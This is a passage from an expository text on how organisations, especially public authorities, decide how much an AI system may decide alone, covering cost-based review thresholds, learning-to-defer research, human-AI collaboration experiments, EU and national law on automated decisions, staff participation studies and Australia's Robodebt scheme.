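Reviewing costs more than accepting when p is below c/A, and more than rejecting when p is above 1 − c/R. The office should review everything in between.

Suppose a review costs €5, a wrong acceptance €100 and a wrong rejection €250. The two thresholds are then 0.05 and 0.98. Accepting a document with a score of 0.03 costs €3 on average, which is less than a review. For a document with a score of 0.50, accepting would cost €50 on average and rejecting €125, so a review is cheaper.

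In the textbook version of the rule, both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review with a penalty of 0.2, so the system decides alone when the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The system treats scores of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way, so the scores only have to put each case on the right side of a threshold.

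A review can also be too expensive to use at all. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that when both kinds of mistake cost 1, a review has to cost less than 0.5, the average cost of a random guess. With the signature costs above, the limit is about €71.

Staff shortages raise the cost of a review. If each document a case worker opens displaces other work worth €5, the true cost is €10, and the thresholds become 0.10 and 0.96. An office that doesn't know the value of the displaced work can instead raise c until its staff can handle the number of reviews. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a similar method by Pietraszek, which minimises the cost of mistakes while keeping the share of undecided cases below a set limit.

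So costs and staffing determine the thresholds, and the model's quality determines how many documents fall between them. Suppose 1,000 documents arrive in a month, 100 of them unsigned, and the office can choose between two calibrated models. The table shows how many documents get each score.

| Score for "missing" | Weaker model | Stronger model | Treatment if a review costs €5 | Treatment if it costs €10 |
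|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 880 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.02 | 550 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.07 | 200 | 20 | Review | Accept |
| 0.30 | 250 | 0 | Review | Review |
| 0.53 | 0 | 20 | Review | Review |
| 0.99 | 0 | 80 | Reject | Reject |

When a review costs €5, case workers open 450 documents a month if the office uses the weaker model and 40 if it uses the stronger one. When the office is short of staff, they open 250 with the weaker model and 20 with the stronger one. At €5 per review, reviews and mistakes together cost about €3,350 a month with the weaker model and €1,280 with the stronger one, compared with €5,000 for checking every document by hand.

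The first reviews prevent the most errors. With the weaker model, 75 of the 250 documents that score 0.30 are unsigned, compared with 14 of the next 200 and 11 of the last 550. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) credits Chow with the general form of this trade-off, in which extra referrals keep reducing errors, but by less and less.

The same calculation can include the Danish authority's rule that a person must stand behind every rejection. The rule in effect treats an automatic rejection as infinitely costly, which moves the upper threshold to 1. With the stronger model, the 80 documents that score 0.99 then go to case workers too. The number of reviews triples from 40 to 120, but the total cost rises by only €200 a month, because the office no longer pays for wrong rejections. Managers who think they can't afford a human check on every rejection could do a similar calculation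 before ruling it out.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Case workers are not perfect. Suppose they miss one in ten unsigned documents and wrongly reject one signed document in 50. The expected cost of a review is now

c + p × 0.10 × A + (1 − p) × 0.02 × R.

Accepting a document costs less than reviewing it when p is below (c + 0.02 × R) / (0.90 × A + 0.02 × R), which is 10/95, or about 0.11. Rejecting it costs less than reviewing it when p is above about 0.94. The range of scores worth reviewing has shrunk at both ends because a review no longer guarantees the right answer. Reviewers' mistakes move the lower threshold about as much as the staff shortage did. Most of that effect comes from wrong rejections, which are rare but expensive, and most documents near the lower threshold are signed and so could be wrongly rejected.

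People are better at some cases than at others, which a single error rate doesn't show. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system that either answers or passes the case to a person, depending on which of them is more likely to be right. If all mistakes are equally bad and the person's time is ignored, a model that is 85% likely to be right about a document should pass it to a case worker who gets 95% of such documents right, but keep it if the case worker gets only 80% right. Their method can also count the person's time as a reason not to pass a case on.

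One way to build such a system is to train the model first, estimate separately how often the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can concentrate on cases the person finds hard. Suppose case workers read handwritten signatures perfectly but struggle with digital ones. A simple model trained on all documents might be mediocre at both, whereas joint training lets it specialise in digital signatures and leave the handwritten ones to the case workers.

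One of their tests involved sorting small photographs into ten categories, with a simulated expert who knew five of the categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training examples, joint training produced 70.1% correct answers and the separate method 62.3%. In another test, which simulated a typical person from real people's answers, joint training raised the combined accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%. It also gave the model less agency, since the model decided about half of the images alone, compared with nearly 80% under the separate method.

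An office should evaluate the whole arrangement as well as its parts, because the combined result can be unfair even if the reviewer is fair, when the system decides which cases the reviewer gets. Mozannar and Sontag tested a model and a simulated expert on detecting hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for the expert. It rose to 0.449 when the separate method divided the tweets between them, and joint training did not do significantly better.

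Learning to defer also needs the person's answers to cases where the truth is known, and many offices lack this data. The experts in these tests were mostly simulated, so we can learn little from the results about tired case workers. Researchers have since worked on some of the practical problems. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers the case of several experts and a limited budget, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method for handling missing expert answers and uneven workloads.

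### People may try less when the system improves

In both calculations, the reviewer's accuracy is fixed, but it may depend on how much the system does. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this with an economic model in which an organisation gives the final say to either a person or an AI system.

The system finds the best option with probability E, without extra effort or expense. The person finds it with probability e, which rises with effort, but the person dislikes effort. The person knows how good the system is and who has the final say before deciding how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks the final say can still report a finding, and the other uses it if it has none of its own.

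If the system has the final say, the person's work matters only when the system finds nothing. The person therefore works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b, where E is the chance that the system finds something and b is the value to the person of getting their preferred option. If the person has the final say, they work until that burden equals (1 − βE) × b, where β is at most 1 and measures how well the system's choice suits them. So the person works at least as hard with the final say as without it, and in both cases works less as the system gets better.

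This can leave the organisation worse off. Suppose a person working alone finds the answer in 80% of cases, the person and the organisation want the same thing, and the person's success rate falls in proportion to E. A system that finds the answer half the time cuts the person's rate to 40%. The system then succeeds in 50% of cases and the person in 40% of the rest, for a total of 70%, down from 80% without the system. Under these assumptions, the organisation gains only if the system succeeds in more than 75% of cases.

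Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want a less reliable AI system than it could have, so that its staff keep making an effort. It might even choose a system whose biased recommendations the staff dislike, because they would work harder to avoid them. But if the staff's goals are very different from the organisation's, the organisation should give the system the final say, even if the system is imperfect.

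The paper offers no data, and its analysis leaves out most other ways to motivate people. An office could slip documents with known answers into the queue and see which reviewers miss them, which seems a much better remedy than buying a worse model. Still, the basic point affects the review rule, because an office that measured its case workers' error rate before introducing a model may be using the wrong figure afterwards.

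### A test with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people respond to an AI's estimates instead of assuming it. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 online participants to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. Beside each statement they saw a calibrated estimate of the probability that it was true, from OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access.

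This first stage showed how often people are right at each value of the estimate. If the estimate is x, the AI system alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. An office should automate a case when that probability is higher than the person's success rate at that estimate. This is the review rule when reviews are free, all mistakes are equally bad and the reviewer's accuracy has been measured.

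When the estimate was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the system would have been right 50% of the time. But when the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy was therefore to automate those cases and send the rest to people together with the estimate.

In September, researchers tested five policies on new participants, following a plan registered as *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Each participant judged eight statements under each policy.

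| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without help | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI system decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The system decides clear cases, people the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The system decides clear cases, people the rest with the estimate | 74.9% |

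Dividing the cases between people and the system worked better than giving them all to either one. Showing people the estimate helped when they decided every case, but made almost no difference once the system had taken the clear ones. All the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first stage, so an office might be able to measure its staff once and then compare several arrangements by calculation.

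Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the system was certain than when it was completely unsure, which is the effect that worries Athey and colleagues. But this did little harm to participants' judgement, and withholding the system's estimate would not have helped. The bigger problem was that participants were overconfident in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI system would have added only 0.1.

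Professionals may behave differently. An earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI system's information and overlooked the correlation between its predictions and their own information (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The study still made a similar recommendation, which was to send most cases either to a radiologist or to the system, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless these mistakes can be corrected.

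Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model that second mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose a case worker suspects a company because of its crowded address, then sees a high fraud score based on the same address. A case worker who treats the score as independent confirmation counts the address twice. In the model, if what the person and the system know overlaps enough, assistance never helps, and the best arrangement switches directly from people alone to the system alone as the system improves.

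In a 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. They kept the thresholds at 0.33 and 0.69 because those depend on how people respond. The share of statements between the thresholds fell from 45.5% to 13.9% because the newer model was unsure less often. The model alone was 86.4% accurate, and sending the uncertain statements to people would add about 0.4 percentage points. That is roughly 35 human checks for each extra correct answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. If people's time costs anything, many of those checks would not be worth making.

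This last result is a prediction, because the researchers ran no new trial with people. The participants were amateurs who lost little by being wrong. A case worker who knows the register well might beat a model over a wider range of scores, so an office would have to measure its own staff's performance before using these thresholds.

### A rule in words

Some decisions come up once and have no useful scores. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, propose a qualitative rule for manufacturers. It depends partly on what the company has recorded in a form that an AI system can use, such as past events, facts about its products, predictions, safety rules and procedures. It also depends on whether the problem is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goals are and how many solutions are possible. The rule has three outcomes:

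- The system takes responsibility when the company has good historical data and predictions, the task is routine and mistakes are forgiving.
- Person and system share the work on non-routine tasks with possibly serious consequences. The system may suggest a decision, but the person usually carries it out or controls it.
- The person takes responsibility when the goals are abstract, or when the situation is new and the system has no access to the relevant rules, procedures or facts.

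One of their examples is inspecting car parts for paint defects. The company has thousands of labelled examples and can easily correct mistakes, so the system sorts the parts alone. When a new kind of part arrives, the system still sorts, but a person checks its work. Their other example is choosing a factory site. The system can screen locations, but people decide, because the choice is rare and hard to reverse, and it involves negotiating with other parties.

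Marx and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and have not tested whether companies that follow the rule do better. The rule also doesn't cover every task. Checking new companies for fraud is routine, and the authority has past cases to learn from, but a mistake can do serious harm. The first outcome applies only when mistakes are forgiving and the second only when the task is non-routine, so neither fits. Two managers could also disagree about what counts as "forgiving", and the rule doesn't determine whether a case worker should see 40 documents or 450.

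The review rule can be used to answer that last question but would be useless for the factory, because nobody has a calibrated probability that a site will turn out badly. The two methods therefore work best in sequence. A company can first use the qualitative rule to identify candidate tasks for automatic decisions, then calculate thresholds for those with enough past cases.

Marx and colleagues also suggest that companies sometimes return fully automatable work to people, so that staff keep their skills. A company following the review rule would never do this, because the rule counts only the mistakes a review prevents today. A case worker would not be given a document with a score of 0.01, for example, even to stay in practice.

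### When the scores or the records are wrong

Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and others found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. Suppose 300 documents each have an estimated 0.04 probability of being unsigned, but 12% of them are unsigned. The rule accepts them all because 0.04 is below the 0.05 threshold. Each acceptance costs €12 on average instead of €4, so the office loses €2,100 compared with reviewing them at €5 each.

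An office can correct the scores by grouping past documents with similar scores and counting how many in each group were unsigned. Agarwal and colleagues did the equivalent with 200 groups of statements. The office can also choose thresholds without interpreting the scores, by trying different pairs of thresholds on cases with known answers and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a stricter method for language models. They study a system in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it, and the first may revise the answer several times before it passes. A high score doesn't guarantee a good answer, since the scoring component may miss errors such as a figure from the wrong year. They prove that raising the score needed to pass does not necessarily lower the error rate among the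 answers that pass.

One method starts from the error rate an organisation will tolerate, such as 5%. Before launch, the workflow runs on pilot tasks with randomly assigned thresholds, and experts judge the answers that pass. A statistical test then identifies which combinations of threshold and number of attempts reliably keep the error rate below the limit. From those, the organisation picks the one that lets the system handle the most tasks.

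The test requires many checked answers even for a modest guarantee. To be 95% confident that the error rate at a single threshold is below 5%, experts would have to check 59 answers and find no mistakes, or 93 and find only one. They would have to check more answers to compare several thresholds.

In a case study with questions about financial reports, the share of tasks the system handled alone rose from 2.5% to about 24% as expert checks accumulated, and around 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the tasks. The guarantee holds only while the AI components stay the same and the pilot tasks resemble the later ones. It also depends on the experts being right, which is a reasonable assumption when they identify a reporting year but much less so when they assess a suspicion of fraud.

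After launch, the office often learns the outcome only for cases that someone acted on, as with fraud warnings. If it raises the lower threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 during a staff shortage, it stops finding out what share of the documents between those values is unsigned. If that share later rises from 7% to 20%, the calculation will still support the looser threshold unless staff check some of these documents at random.

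### What the numbers add to a negotiation

People can dispute the costs themselves. A figure of €250 for a wrong rejection might cover the staff time spent on a complaint but not the contract a founder lost while waiting. People who disagree about whose losses count will put different numbers into the same formula, and they can't use it to settle that disagreement.

The calculation can still show whether a disagreement about costs matters. Suppose one manager estimates that accepting an unsigned document costs €50 and another estimates €400. If each review costs €5, the lower threshold is 0.10 for the first manager and 0.0125 for the second. With the weaker model from the table, the first manager would have staff review 250 documents a month and the second would have them review all 1,000. With the stronger model, the managers would want 20 and 40 reviewed, and they could probably settle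 on 40 quickly without agreeing about the cost.

The office can also run the calculation backwards to find out what an existing threshold implies. In the earlier fraud example, companies reached a case worker's list at a score of 0.80. Investigating a company is worthwhile when p × A is greater than c, where c includes the harm that an investigation does to an honest business. A threshold of 0.80 is right only if missing a fraud is 1.25 times as bad as an investigation. Few people who work on fraud would accept that figure. If they think missing a fraud is as bad as 20 investigations, the threshold should be 0.05. The list would probably be far too long for the staff available, and the case workers would have a reason to ask for more investigators instead of another adjustment to the model.

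## Who settles the level?

Case workers who want a lower fraud threshold or more investigators have to persuade someone who can approve the change. But some parts of the AI system's level of agency are not negotiable within the organisation, because legislators and courts have already fixed them.

### What the law removes from negotiation

In the European Union, the main limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers a fully automated refusal of a benefit, but not the sorting of someone's letter into the right tray.

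Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the result. The third exception matters most to public authorities, and presumably explains how some Danish authorities can let software decide most cases in areas such as illness benefits.

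The GDPR protects people, not companies. Article 22 may not apply when the Danish Business Authority rejects a limited company's filing, although it could apply to a decision about a sole trader or a named founder.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far organisations can use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having a model produce a score and a person sign the decision (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also saw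 that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank, which hadn't calculated it, couldn't.

So the effective level can matter legally even when the formal level gives a person the final decision. The ruling's meaning is less clear for an office that uses its own model. A high fraud score at the Danish authority leads to an investigation, and the case worker may clear the company, so the score does not determine the outcome as SCHUFA's did. But if case workers confirmed nearly every warning about sole traders without investigating, it would be hard to argue that the Court's reasoning did not apply.

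In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled on what people can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because most people would not understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

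Under this ruling, an office that can't produce such an explanation for a neural network has a legal reason not to use it for automatic decisions about people. "Actually applied" is also a hard standard for language models to meet, because the explanations they generate for their outputs can be unreliable.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to make human oversight possible (Article 14). The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so the Act does not prescribe one level for every task. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though they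 may still not keep control in practice. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but does not need their agreement.

The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, and many systems for hiring and managing staff. Checking company documents for signatures is not on the list, so these duties probably would not apply to the Danish authority's Signature model.

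These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, which The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2028. An organisation that sets a level in late 2026 therefore has to comply with the GDPR now and prepare for the AI Act's oversight duties.

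Finland has gone further than the EU rules require. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that a person drew up in advance. That wording excludes learning systems from making the decision, because a pattern a model has learned from examples is not a rule that a person drew up. The requirement applies only to automatic decisions, so it seems to leave room for a model that advises an official.

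The Danish authority's programmed full-stop rules for annual statements would fit under the Finnish statute much more easily than its Signature model would. If a confident "signed" result led straight to registration, part of the decision would rest on a learned pattern. That would remain a problem under the statute even if a case worker could have checked the result in a second.

In the UK, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 and lets organisations automate significant decisions more freely. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter rules remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so having someone approve it without properly considering it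 doesn't take it outside the rules.

In most of the EU, a public authority would need a law authorising it to let a learned model refuse student grants without an official's involvement. Finland's general statute would not allow this. UK data protection law would permit it with the required safeguards, as long as the model didn't rely on sensitive data.

### Who has a say in US public bodies

Within the legal limits, someone still has to decide whether to use a model and how much to let it do. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 16 people in three US public bodies about how these decisions are made. Six were leaders, six built or evaluated AI tools, and only four were front-line workers or their managers.

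A single leader could stop a project. One manager described a tool for scoring reports of possible child maltreatment that was never used because a director opposed it. The director had dealt with child services as a teenage parent from a minority and doubted that the tool would have helped. The manager thought it would have helped by rating the family as very low risk. Front-line workers often had doubts about AI tools too, but they had no comparable power to stop them.

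Developers also consulted front-line managers and workers late. They asked some managers whether the factors that weighed most heavily in a model made sense, and asked workers to try out tools before launch. By then, others had chosen what the model would predict and whether staff could depart from its advice, two choices that largely determine how much agency the system has.

The invitation came late partly because leaders and developers misread the objections. They thought front-line workers feared for their jobs or didn't understand the technology, so they focused on convincing them. The workers Kawakami and colleagues spoke to had a more practical complaint, which was that the model needed consistent data and they would have to enter it. One had heard people say that using the tool only meant pushing a button, and said those people don't understand the work.

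Taking part in a pilot did not give workers much influence either. One said colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it, perhaps because they were afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. Managers from the front line were consulted earlier, but one worker thought people in those positions forget what an ordinary day is like.

People outside the organisation also influenced the level. Some lawyers advised against building a decision tool at all, because its output could become evidence in a lawsuit. One worker, who had piloted a tool for deciding whether children in care could return to their parents, expected lawyers to quote a reassuring score in court while staff were reporting violence in the home. A score that was formally only advice could then outweigh the worker's own judgement. Several interviewees wanted to involve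 legal experts earlier, but one leader preferred to avoid lawyers because they considered only the risks.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers approached 19 public bodies, three took part, and their contacts at those three determined who was interviewed. All four front-line participants came from the same organisation. Still, the leaders themselves described trying to win over front-line staff after the important choices had been made, which supports the main finding.

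### Deciding whether to use a model at all

Some of the same researchers tried to move the discussion earlier. For *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) worked with 32 people from four public bodies and three community advocacy groups on questions to discuss before anyone commits to a project. The participants were seven leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven front-line decision-makers and 11 community advocates.

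The result is a set of 132 questions, with 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the organisation will run the system afterwards. One question is what evidence there is that the problem exists. For another, the group imagines that the tool works perfectly and considers what new problems this would create elsewhere. For a fraud model, perfect detection might produce more cases than investigators could handle.

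An organisation would use the guidebook in four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and decides who should attend.
2. The group discusses a selection of the questions, and the facilitator records disagreements and gaps in what people know.
3. The facilitator writes up a recommendation, with the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and any further work.
4. The organisation publishes the report, invites comments and responds to them.

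The original design required everyone to agree before the project could continue. The researchers dropped this requirement after participants called it impractical. The change makes the process easier to use, but it also lets an organisation record front-line workers' objections to a system and adopt it anyway.

Front-line workers suggested ways to make the discussion fair. One wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy colleagues would otherwise stay away and those who came might not be representative. Another suggestion was for front-line workers to meet separately first and then present a shared position to the leaders and developers. This seems sensible in an office where people hesitate to contradict a developer in person.

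The guidebook is weaker on data. It suggests that AI practitioners alone might discuss data and modelling, although one of its questions is who should help decide which data to leave out. Case workers at the Danish authority helped choose the training examples, but an office that followed the guidebook's suggestion could exclude its case workers from that choice.

The facilitator, who picks the topics and the participants, also has a lot of power over the outcome. The study covers the guidebook's design, and pilots are still to come, so it offers no evidence that the discussions lead to better decisions.

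*To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, sets out steps for US public bodies deciding whether to use AI. A public body first identifies a pressing problem and lists possible solutions, including some without any technology. It then assesses an AI solution by the evidence that it works for this use, the quality of the data, the organisation's readiness and the risks. It compares AI with the alternatives only after this assessment, and publishes its reasoning if it goes ahead.

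During the COVID-19 pandemic, California's employment department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The system led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of which were legitimate. Giving the system less agency might have let staff catch many of these mistakes, but only if the department had enough people to check the claims. Without them, a different solution may have been better.

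Some governments require this kind of comparison. Srinivasan and Laird report that public bodies in Virginia must determine that AI is the best of several options before they use it. Such a rule makes leaving a task to staff a real option.

### What Danish case workers wanted

*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop that the researchers held with the Danish social workers' association in October 2019. About 35 case workers attended, and nine or ten of them had worked in job centres, which help unemployed people back into work. The case workers discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, and then voted on whether an algorithm should make four decisions about the client, advise on them, or do neither.

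| Decision | Algorithm decides | Algorithm advises | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical documents | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move the client to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Of the 86 votes, 66 were for advice and only ten for an automatic decision. Nine of those ten concerned the request for documents, which many participants saw as almost routine.

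The case workers wanted advice partly because it would help them persuade other people. Managers have to approve the cost of medical reports, and an AI system's recommendation could support a request. Case workers could also tell a client that most people in the same situation had benefited from an internship. This second use deserves some caution because the client may find it harder to refuse an internship that the software supports, and no clients voted at the workshop.

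In later interviews, the decision to request medical documents looked much less routine. A client may take the request as a sign of distrust, which can damage a relationship the case worker depends on. One case worker had recently met a client in a psychiatric hospital and thought collecting the records was not necessarily the right first step. Doctors are still working out the diagnosis for some clients. The right time to ask depends on facts like these, which a rule for automatic requests would not take into account.

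Flügge and colleagues conclude that case workers themselves can oversimplify a decision when they think about it in the abstract. So involving staff early is not enough if they only get a description of a proposed system. An office would learn more by asking case workers what would have happened if the software had decided ten recent cases.

One participant said that advice from the software would be welcome but should not be archived, because the case worker was still the specialist. This resembles the American worker's fear of lawyers. Once an organisation stores a recommendation, anyone who goes against it may have to defend the choice. But without a record, nobody can later check whether the advice was any good. Staff and managers could reasonably disagree about whether to keep one, and the decision affects how free the case worker is to ignore the system.

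### Knowledge from both sides

Staff can still affect what a system does after leaders have decided to build it. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025) followed three projects through interviews with 11 people. An Australian tax office wanted to predict who would fall behind on land tax. An Australian hospital wanted to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, among patients in its emergency waiting room. A US conglomerate wanted to check the safety documents of about 80,000 new contractors a year. All three systems were meant to support experts who would make the decisions.

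The developers needed the experts to explain the work. At the tax office, for example, a team leader took them through each step of collecting a debt, from the first notice to legal action. The developers then explained the models to the staff. A business architect, who worked between the two groups, told staff that even a 90% probability of default should not trigger a letter automatically, because the model could be wrong. Here the people introducing the system set a limit on its agency.

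The conglomerate's compliance manager had developed the criteria for judging the documents and was probably one of the best at applying them. In a blind test, an early version of the model exposed mistakes in the manager's own assessments, which changed the manager's view of the experts. Evidence like this can justify giving a model more of the work, but the company still lets reviewers override the model, and a second expert looks at the document if a contractor disputes the result.

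The hospital project uncovered a different kind of mistake. The plan assumed that nurses regularly walked through the waiting room to look for changes in patients' condition, but the team discovered that they were too busy with paperwork and other patients to do so. Learning this required someone who worked in the department, because the official procedure couldn't have revealed it. A system that relied on those rounds to catch what it missed would have had no such backup.

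Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give more evidence about how a system should work than about who could have refused it, and they interviewed no triage nurses. They caution that their findings apply mainly to organisations with control over development.

People who connect case workers with developers can become powerful themselves. *Navigating power dynamics in the public sector through AI-driven algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which draws on 30 interviews in a large public institution, describes tensions between operational managers, analysts who serve the whole organisation, and in-house analysts. The in-house analysts had both technical and institutional knowledge, and their influence was growing. If only one person can explain to the developers why case workers object, the developers' understanding of the objection depends heavily on how that person explains it.

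### When employees bargain

Consultation leaves the final decision with the employer, but a collective agreement can take away part of that control. In the best-known example, the Writers Guild of America reached a contract covering generative AI with the Hollywood film and television studios in September 2023, after a strike of nearly five months.

Under that contract, a writer could use AI if the company agreed, but the company couldn't require it. This gave each writer a veto over using AI in their own work, which is much stronger than a right to comment on a pilot. The company also had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated. Such text did not count as literary material, which protected writers' pay and credit when they reworked it. The contract didn't specify how much of a script AI could produce.

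The writers could stop production, and the studios had no obvious replacement for them. Few case workers have these advantages. A case worker who must use the authority's software has no comparable power to block it, and many public employees also face legal restrictions on strikes.

German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a firm, can bargain without a strike. By law, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This covers a lot of office software, but the right depends on monitoring, not on how work is divided between people and AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from allowing staff to use ChatGPT. The staff used private accounts through a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did.

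By the same reasoning, a works council would probably have a say over a system that records how often each employee overrules it. The council could then make its consent to these records depend on other terms, such as whether staff may mute the model. But software that kept no records about individuals could take over much more of the work without triggering this particular right.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when staff know about a problem but have no power to act on it. From 2015, the department that paid welfare benefits used the scheme to find people who had supposedly received too much. It was rule-based automation without machine learning. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

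The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The student's annual income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The calculation therefore counts A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits, when the student earned nothing, and produces a debt the student doesn't owe.

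Staff used to investigate such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, the department removed most of this checking, and recipients had to prove that the calculation was wrong, sometimes years after they had left the job.

Employees saw the problem and objected. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. Lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way was not consistent with the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was losing in court. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

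Anyone could follow the scheme's arithmetic, but being interpretable did not protect against the problem. The Finnish requirement that a person write the rules in advance would not have caught it by itself either. The rules also have to be lawful, and someone with the power to stop the scheme has to listen when a lawyer or case worker says they aren't.

### How typical is the Danish process?

None of these studies measures how often case workers help set the level, so any answer rests on a few cases. Most of these cases look less cooperative than the Danish Business Authority, where many projects start with case workers. In the American interviews, front-line workers mostly became involved at the pilot stage. In the Finnish accounting firm, the AI unit chose the task to automate.

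The authority isn't typical of Denmark either. The national labour-market authority introduced a model that predicts which newly unemployed people risk staying out of work for long. Flügge and colleagues observed that case workers struggled to understand its predictions and were unsure of their value.

The three projects that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues followed come closest to the Danish process. But Rinta-Kahila also co-wrote the articles about the Danish authority, and the team chose organisations that were trying to explain their models, so the similarity is weaker support than it seems for treating the Danish process as typical. The process is better seen as an example of what an organisation can do.

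Developers may be more cooperative when they depend on the staff. The Danish lab needed case workers to label documents and describe fraud, and the tax office's developers needed someone to explain how debts are collected. Robodebt's designers needed only tax records and a simple formula, so they could build the scheme without the people who knew why it would fail. This is a conjecture from a few very different cases, and political pressure to recover money surely mattered in Australia too.

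If the conjecture is right, general-purpose language models could weaken case workers' position. An office can set one up without asking staff to label training examples, and it may not discover what the case workers know until the system is in use. Managers who want that knowledge earlier would have to make consultation a formal requirement. The AI Act does not require it, since Article 26 only obliges employers to inform staff, and only about high-risk systems.

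## Does a human with the final say keep control in practice?

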